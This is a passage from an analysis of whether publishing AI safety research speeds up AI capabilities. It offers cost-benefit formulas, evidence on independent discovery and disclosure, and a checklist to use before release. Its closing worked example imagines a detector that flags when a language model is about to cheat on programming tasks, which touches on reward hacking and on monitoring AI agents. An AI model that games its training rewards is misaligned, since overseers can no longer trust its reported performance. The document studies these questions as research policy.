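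A method that reduces compute costs saves more money when the budget is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* states that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A method that cut that by 1 per cent would save $500 million a year. But a company that can triple its budget in a year will gain much more from the new processors than from a 1 per cent saving.

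When compute is scarce, an untested idea is worth less and a proven way to save compute is worth more. Most safety papers that contain an idea for better training offer an untested one. RLHF was closer to a proven way to save compute, since it made a model much more useful to customers for little extra compute. So even if compute generally matters more than ideas, that doesn't settle whether publishing a particular method is safe.

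### Outside researchers and frontier models

Researchers outside the large companies have very little compute compared with those companies. MATS offered each fellow in its summer 2026 programme $12,000 for computing. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 an hour for a processor, this buys 4,000 to 8,000 hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a common AI processor. Those data centres could do the same amount of computing in 8 to 17 seconds, though OpenAI also needs them to serve customers.

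Outsiders therefore tend to study small models, older ones, or whatever a company lets them use through its API. Their findings may not carry over to the best models, as happened with the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4. Such a failure limits both a paper's effect on capabilities and its benefit to safety, so it doesn't show that publishing was worthwhile.

The large companies also know more about what needs fixing in their models. Strauss and colleagues list data that outsiders rarely see, including records of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, training data and internal test results. A developer with these records may already know about a fault that an outsider has just discovered. The developer then has to build any fix into a product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, and outsiders can do little of that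 work.

Research influence is concentrated in the same places. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more total citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. Citations don't measure use in commercial models, and well-known companies attract them easily. But the pattern fits the history of RLHF, process supervision and induction heads, whose best-known papers all came from frontier developers.

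Giving outside researchers access to better models could increase both the safety benefits of their work and the risk that it speeds up capabilities, because their safety findings and any training improvements they found by accident would be more likely to apply to frontier models. The risk depends on the kind of access. Researchers who can only test a model's answers may discover a dangerous behaviour but will learn little about how to train a stronger model. Those who can retrain the model or examine its internal activity could learn much more about both.

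### Developers behind the leaders

Publication probably matters most to capable developers that are somewhat behind the leaders. Several of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. This gap doesn't translate directly into months of lead time, and companies may have unreleased models that are further ahead.

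Speeding up a follower can shorten the leader's head start without bringing the first dangerous system closer. Suppose the leader will build one in 24 months and a follower will do so in 30. If a safety paper saves the follower two months and the leader none, the first system still arrives in month 24, but the second arrives in month 28. People then have four months instead of six to learn from the leader's system before others have one. If the follower releases its parameters, those four months are also the last chance to prepare before anyone can use the system without the developer's supervision.

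The leader could also respond to a competitor catching up by releasing its next model sooner or spending less time testing it. Followers often publish improvements of their own, as DeepSeek did with R1, so a paper that is useless to the leader today can help it later if a follower publishes a better version of the method.

The importance of each effect depends on the danger. What leading developers learn from published research matters most if the concern is that the first very capable system will escape human control. Open models matter more for misuse by criminals, because a company can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. A single figure for how much a paper speeds up AI doesn't separate these effects.

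### When AI systems do the research

The headcount argument is based on numbers of people, but AI systems now do some of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The figure doesn't show that research went 26 per cent faster, since Claude may have taken over tasks that people would otherwise have done.

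Suppose, though, that people did as much as before and Claude's share came on top. Total research would then have grown by a factor of:

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

If AI models made only capabilities research 35 per cent more productive, a ratio of ten to one between capabilities and safety research would become 13.5 to one. Moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would then add about 7 per cent to that work instead of 10, so the side effects of safety research would matter even less. The ratio would stay at ten to one if safety researchers got the same help. Those at frontier developers may get it, but outsiders have to pay for it and often use weaker models.

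If AI agents also read and test published papers, the headcount argument still implies a limit on how much safety researchers contribute on average, but more of the rare useful results will reach readers who can apply them.

As AI agents do more of the research, compute will increasingly determine how much safety and capabilities research can be done. A company could then double its safety research by giving it twice as many processors, without hiring anyone. The figure to track would be the share of compute that goes to safety, which companies rarely disclose. The spending figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai separate final training from other research, but not safety from capabilities.

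## Estimating the effect of one publication

The headcount argument gives a limit on how much safety research adds to capabilities on average, but a researcher with a finished paper needs an estimate for that paper. A rough estimate requires three numbers, which most researchers can at least guess. The formulas below are simple arithmetic, not an established method, and the examples use made-up figures.

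### Rate gains

A rate gain makes all later progress faster. Suppose a safety group publishes a tool that finds errors in training code, and developers who use it get through their experiments sooner. Without the publication, they would have built something similar later. The publication brings dangerous capabilities forward by about:

time gained ≈ p × g × L

Here p is the chance that developers adopt the result, g is the fraction by which it speeds up their progress, and L is the counterfactual lag. With a 5 per cent chance of adoption, a 1 per cent speedup and a lag of 12 months, the expected gain is a little over four hours:

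0.05 × 0.01 × 365 ≈ 0.2 days

If the leading developers are certain to adopt the tool and it speeds them up by 5 per cent, the gain is more than two weeks:

1 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 days

A gain of 18 days is more than Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own early work at OpenAI and less than the four weeks or more that Habryka's figures imply for RLHF. After 12 months, developers would have had the tool anyway, so progress then runs at the same speed with or without the publication, but the field keeps the 18 days it gained. If dangerous capabilities would arrive before the lag ends, the formula should use the time until they arrive instead of L.

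Setting all three numbers high can easily exaggerate the effect. Developers adopt an idea most readily when they are already looking for something like it, but then they would probably have found it soon anyway. If nobody is looking for the idea, the lag may be many years, but few people will notice the paper. If the concern is losing control of the first very capable system, p and g should describe the leading companies.

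### Level gains

A level gain is a one-time advance that others later match. Suppose a paper describes a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a third. At the growth in training compute given earlier, that saving equals about three and a half months of progress. Without the paper, developers would have found the method themselves six months later and caught up.

If the first dangerous system is five years away, this publication doesn't bring it forward at all. If it is four months away, the publication could bring it forward by as much as three and a half months. The size of the step therefore matters only if the threshold falls within the lag or shortly after it. Nobody knows when that will be, so an author has to average over the possibilities. If the threshold is equally likely to fall at any time in the next H years, the expected gain is:

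expected time gained ≈ p × S × L / H

S is the size of the step, measured in days of normal progress. If adoption is certain, the step is 105 days, the lag is half a year and the threshold falls somewhere in the next ten years, the result is about five days. This is an average over a more than 90 per cent chance that the paper makes no difference and a small chance that people lose months because of it.

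The formula leaves out compounding, which can turn a level gain into a rate gain. A better model may help its developer's own researchers. If it makes them 2 per cent faster for the six months before rivals would have matched the model, the field moves ahead by 3.6 days permanently. A better product can also bring in money sooner, which a company may use to order data centres earlier. How much of this lead lasts depends on whether investment would have caught up later. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about this in the case of ChatGPT. RLHF was a level gain as a training method, and most of the dispute over it concerns its effect on investment.

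### How soon others would find the same result

The lag is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* assumes that someone else will probably do the same work within six months. Studies of simultaneous discovery can help test this assumption. If several groups often reach the same result in the same year, another group will soon find a result that was withheld.

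Independent discovery seems to be rare in most fields. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the evidence. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein models in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on about 2.9 per cent of proteins. Disputes between American patent applicants over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of patents.

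These rates imply very long lags. If each project takes a year and the chance of rediscovery stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. The average wait, one divided by the yearly chance, is 33 to 50 years. An average wait of six months would mean that someone finds the result within a year about 86 per cent of the time, so the two estimates can't both be true of the same kind of paper.

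They may well be true of different kinds of results. New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people expect to be big, and rare for other ideas. Isolated groups can also work on different problems and so miss each other's discoveries. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked extensively on a type of problem that had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years. AI companies are much less isolated, and they all want cheaper training and better reasoning. A result that would clearly help with either probably has a lag of months. An odd theoretical result might have a lag of decades, although it is also less likely to help anyone build a stronger model.

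Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 AI papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The method comes from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, who developed it on physics papers and a general collection of more than 55 million papers. They trained a model on chains of citations to give each paper two vectors, or lists of numbers. The past vector places a paper near the work it builds on, and the future vector near the work that builds on it. Two papers with nearly the same future vector led to the same later research, so they may be the same discovery made twice.

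Huang found 483,809 pairs of ICLR papers from the same year with very similar future vectors. Nearly all of them disappeared on closer inspection:

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Very similar future vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers in a recognised topic | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic | 4 |

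Huang counts one of the last four pairs as confirmed, because neither paper cites the other and many later papers cite both. Huang concludes from these results that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics.

This is weak evidence for long lags. Requiring three citations removed 99.9 per cent of the pairs, mostly because papers with so few citations can't be tested, not because they had been shown to be different discoveries. A twin published at another conference, or kept inside a company, would not appear in the data. The comparison with physics may also be uneven, since Kim and colleagues include cases where the same authors split one breakthrough across two papers, and Huang excludes such cases. Even the confirmed pair is doubtful, because one paper is about how robots can learn whether objects fit together and the other is a benchmark for safe handling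 by robot hands.

Huang's own explanation suggests that lags are short. AI researchers post preprints long before a conference, so a second group with the same idea usually sees the first paper in time to cite it or change direction. If a team abandons its version three weeks before finishing, the lag was three weeks, but the data contain no simultaneous discovery. A low count of simultaneous discoveries could therefore mean either that nobody else is close or that everybody reads the preprints. The study doesn't measure the lag in months in either case.

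An author can often get a better estimate by counting competitors. Suppose five groups are working on the same problem and each has a 3 per cent chance of solving it in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is about 14 per cent, so the average wait is about seven months. The author then subtracts the time developers would need to put the paper to use. These estimates are hard to check because few such lags have been measured. In one case, students took six months to match GPT-2, but they had OpenAI's paper to work from.

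### How likely adoption is and how much it would help

Most papers have little influence even on other researchers. In Huang's data, only about 36 per cent of submissions were cited by another ICLR paper, although this figure excludes citations from elsewhere. Adopting a method takes much more work than citing it, because a frontier developer has to test it at scale first. A 5 per cent chance of adoption is therefore probably too high an estimate for an ordinary safety paper.

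Expert opinion may not help much in finding the exceptions. Huang compared reviewers' scores with a measure of how far each paper later turned research away from earlier work, and found almost no correlation (no more than 0.005 in either direction). Accepted and rejected papers also scored about the same on this measure. But the measure is unreliable for single papers. When Huang generated its training data in a different order and with fewer samples, the new ranking correlated slightly negatively with the original. It also put a famous paper on image generation in the bottom 30 per cent. Reviewers could be better at spotting important work than this comparison suggests, especially since nobody had asked them to predict influence.

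The best starting point for estimating g is an experiment that trains the same model with and without the method. A benchmark's capabilities correlation can't be used to estimate g, because it compares different models. If the method saves compute, an author can convert the saving into days of normal progress, as in the example of a level gain. If it saves researchers' time, the author has to account for other delays in their work. A tool that makes people 10 per cent faster at writing code might speed up the whole company by only 1 per cent if they spend most of the week waiting for processors.

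Growth in a paper's topic is an unreliable substitute for g, because every paper in the same topic and year has the same growth figure, whether it started the trend or followed it. Huang labels some papers "topic initiators" and reports that their topics' share of ICLR then grew 7.55 times as much as the share of comparison papers' topics. But Huang applies the label only if the topic's share at least doubles, so the definition guarantees much of that difference.

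### Natural experiments with secrecy and disclosure

Economists have more directly measured how disclosure affects later work by studying events that made some inventions public sooner than others. None of these events involved AI.

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, and checked how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. For firms and inventors outside the government's war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly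 15 per cent more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940.

The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented one generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas. It also kept the technology out of public view. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

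Gross found no effect of secrecy orders on citations for contractors in the war research programme, who could ask permission to show secret inventions to others who needed them. This gives some support to sharing a result with trusted readers, although the contractors also had the government as a customer. Besides hiding information, the orders withheld patent rights and could keep products off the market, so other inventors could lose the chance to study the products as well as the documents. Withheld AI results may also be more likely to leak, because AI researchers change employers and talk to one another, while anyone who broke a secrecy order risked up to two years in prison.

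A change in American law had the opposite effect. Before November 2000, the patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years. Under the new rule, it published most applications after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications with a European twin, a patent filed in Europe for the same invention. The European office had always published after 18 months, so the twins show what would have happened without the change.

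After the change, American patents received 14.7 per cent more follow-on citations within ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29 per cent sooner. Very similar inventions became less common, which suggests that inventors duplicated less of one another's work. Companies whose fields had previously had longer publication delays also increased their research spending. Those with one standard deviation more exposure to the change, equal to publication about 16 months earlier, spent 4 per cent more. Hegde and colleagues did not find the harm to inventors or the slowdown in invention that 26 Nobel laureates had predicted when they opposed early publication.

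The European twins were already public, so the study may understate the value of disclosure. It may also overstate the effect of an AI paper, because a citation can mean only that somebody found an earlier patent while searching. Patents also differ from most AI papers in that the inventor can still forbid others to use the invention after publication, while competitors can use a paper's training method as soon as it is published.

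Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, examined the restrictions that the company Celera placed on the use of its draft of the human genome, published in 2001. Celera charged firms for its data and required them to negotiate a licence for commercial discoveries. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public Human Genome Project also sequenced it, in 2003 at the latest. By 2009, the 1,682 genes that Celera had held averaged 1.2 publications each on their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

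Celera's genes might have been less interesting to researchers. Williams therefore checked whether research on a gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer had less research. After these checks, Williams estimated the loss at 20 to 30 per cent. Anybody could look at the data, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research, so the loss was not an effect of secrecy. The case is closer to a safety group that publishes its code under a restrictive licence. It suggests that such conditions can discourage useful work for years, even if they are lifted after two.

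These studies measure follow-on work on particular inventions or genes, but estimating g requires the effect on the pace of a whole field. If disclosure increases work on one idea by 15 per cent, and that idea accounts for a thousandth of the field's progress, the field speeds up by about 0.015 per cent. The studies also can't show whether safety or capabilities would benefit more. They do make it unlikely that withholding has no effect on later research, which matters for both safety and capabilities.

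### The benefit to safety and the break-even point

An author can estimate the benefit to safety in the same way. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that safety researchers use a paper, that it makes their field 0.5 per cent faster, and that they would otherwise have needed 18 months to get the result:

0.3 × 0.005 × 548 ≈ 0.8 days

Safety researchers are fewer than developers and have less computing power to find the result themselves, so the lag is longer for them. If the lag is short for both groups, publication does little good or harm.

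Dividing the benefit by the harm gives a break-even point:

break-even point = days of safety research gained / days of acceleration

If the paper brings dangerous capabilities forward by 0.2 days, publication is worthwhile as long as the harm from those capabilities arriving one day sooner is less than the benefit of about four days of safety research.

The factor X in Christiano's formula is how much a lost day matters. X is at least one, because everyone working on safety loses that day. But the lost day comes off the end of the period, when more people may be working on safety. The number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. If it keeps doubling every three years, a day six years from now will contain four times as much safety research as a day today, which suggests an X of about four. The true value could be higher, because people outside safety research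 lose the day too.

This calculation leaves out an advantage of early research. Some problems have to be solved in sequential steps, and adding people later doesn't make up for a late start on the first step. A paper that opens a new line of work now may therefore be worth much more than its share of this year's research. An X from 1 to 10 seems defensible, so a paper with a break-even point of 30 is probably safe to publish and one with a break-even point of 0.5 is not. For a paper with a break-even point between 1 and 10, the answer depends on judgement.

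There is even less evidence for the numerator, the safety research gained. RLHF is the case that people have argued about most, but Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimates only the days lost.

### Small chances of large effects

A single set of likely values can badly understate the expected effect. Consider one paper with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Acceleration | Contribution to the average |
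|---|---|---|---|
| No developer uses the paper | 94% | 0 days | 0 |
| Some developers gain a little from it | 5.5% | 2 days | 0.11 days |
| It leads to a training method that the whole industry adopts | 0.5% | 100 days | 0.5 days |

The most likely effect is zero, but the average is 0.61 days, and more than 80 per cent of that comes from an outcome whose chance is guessed to be one in 200. The average would fall to about 0.2 days if the chance were one in 1,000, and rise to 1.1 days if it were one in 100. No author can tell these chances apart by intuition, and a harmless publication record doesn't settle the matter, because a researcher who published a hundred papers, each with a one in 200 chance of this outcome, would still have about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it.

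This doesn't justify treating every paper as dangerous, because safety papers also have a small chance of a very large benefit, and an author who counts only rare disasters will withhold too much. But it does make a few hours spent on the unlikely outcome more useful than a better estimate of the likely one. The author can try to write down how the paper would lead to a method that everyone adopts. If a specialist in training large models finds that account plausible, a higher estimate of the chance is reasonable. If nobody can construct a plausible account, a low estimate is reasonable, though H3 shows that other people may think of a use the author missed.

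### Before release

*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* asked for practical guidelines on when such concerns should stop a project or change how researchers publish it. It suggested that one to four people might spend up to two years on the question. A single author can follow a much shorter procedure:

1. List the parts of the paper separately, such as the idea, the evidence that it works, the code, the data and the trained model. Write down what a developer could do with each.
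2. Decide whether each part offers a rate gain or a level gain, and estimate the chance of adoption, the size of the gain and the lag.
3. Add the worst plausible outcome, with its probability. Ask somebody who trains large models and has no stake in the paper to check it.
4. Estimate the benefit to safety with the same care about what others would have found anyway.
5. Work out the break-even point for the whole paper, then for each part that the author could remove.
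6. Publish everything, leave a part out, delay, or share the result with chosen readers. Keep the estimates and compare them after two years with what happened.

Suppose a university group has built a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to identify when the model is about to cheat on a programming task. The group developed it to monitor AI agents, but in one experiment they used it to discard cheating attempts during reinforcement learning. The model reached the same programming score as without the detector, with 10 per cent less computing power. The group's draft paper covers detection at length and training in a short section.

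The saving is a one-time gain. If this kind of training takes a quarter of a developer's training compute, the method saves 2.5 per cent of the total, or about six and a half days of normal progress. The group guesses that leading developers have a 10 per cent chance of adopting the method from the paper, and that they would otherwise find it within six months because they have strong reasons to stop models from cheating. If the threshold is equally likely to be reached at any time in the next ten years, the expected acceleration is about 0.03 days.

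For the worst plausible outcome, the group imagines that the detector makes much longer training runs possible, because cheating no longer ruins them. That would be a rate gain. The group assumes a 5 per cent speedup, a lag of 12 months and a chance of 1 per cent that all of this happens:

0.01 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 0.18 days

Together, the two figures give an acceleration of about 0.21 days. For the benefit to safety, the group thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that safety researchers take up the detector, that it would make their work 0.5 per cent faster, and that they would otherwise have needed a year. This gives a gain of about 0.37 days of safety research and a break-even point of 1.7. If X is about four, the group should not publish the full draft.

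The group could remove the section on training and its code. Some readers would still think of using the detector for training, so the group assumes that a quarter of the acceleration remains, or about 0.05 days. The detection results provide perhaps 90 per cent of the safety value, or 0.33 days. The shorter paper's break-even point is about six, so it passes.

Including the training section would add about 0.04 days of safety research and 0.16 days of acceleration, so it would break even if a day of acceleration did roughly a quarter as much harm as a day of safety research does good. The group should leave the section out even if the harm and good are equal. This conclusion is firmer than the one about the shorter paper, which would fail if X were eight.

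A colleague who has trained large models might say that cheating rarely limits long training runs. If the group then lowers its estimate of the chance of the worst outcome from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the full draft has a break-even point of about seven and would pass. But the training section would still add about as much to acceleration as to safety research, so there is little reason to include it. In the meantime, the group should avoid mentioning the saving in talks, because an engineer who knows it exists could probably work out the rest from the published detector.
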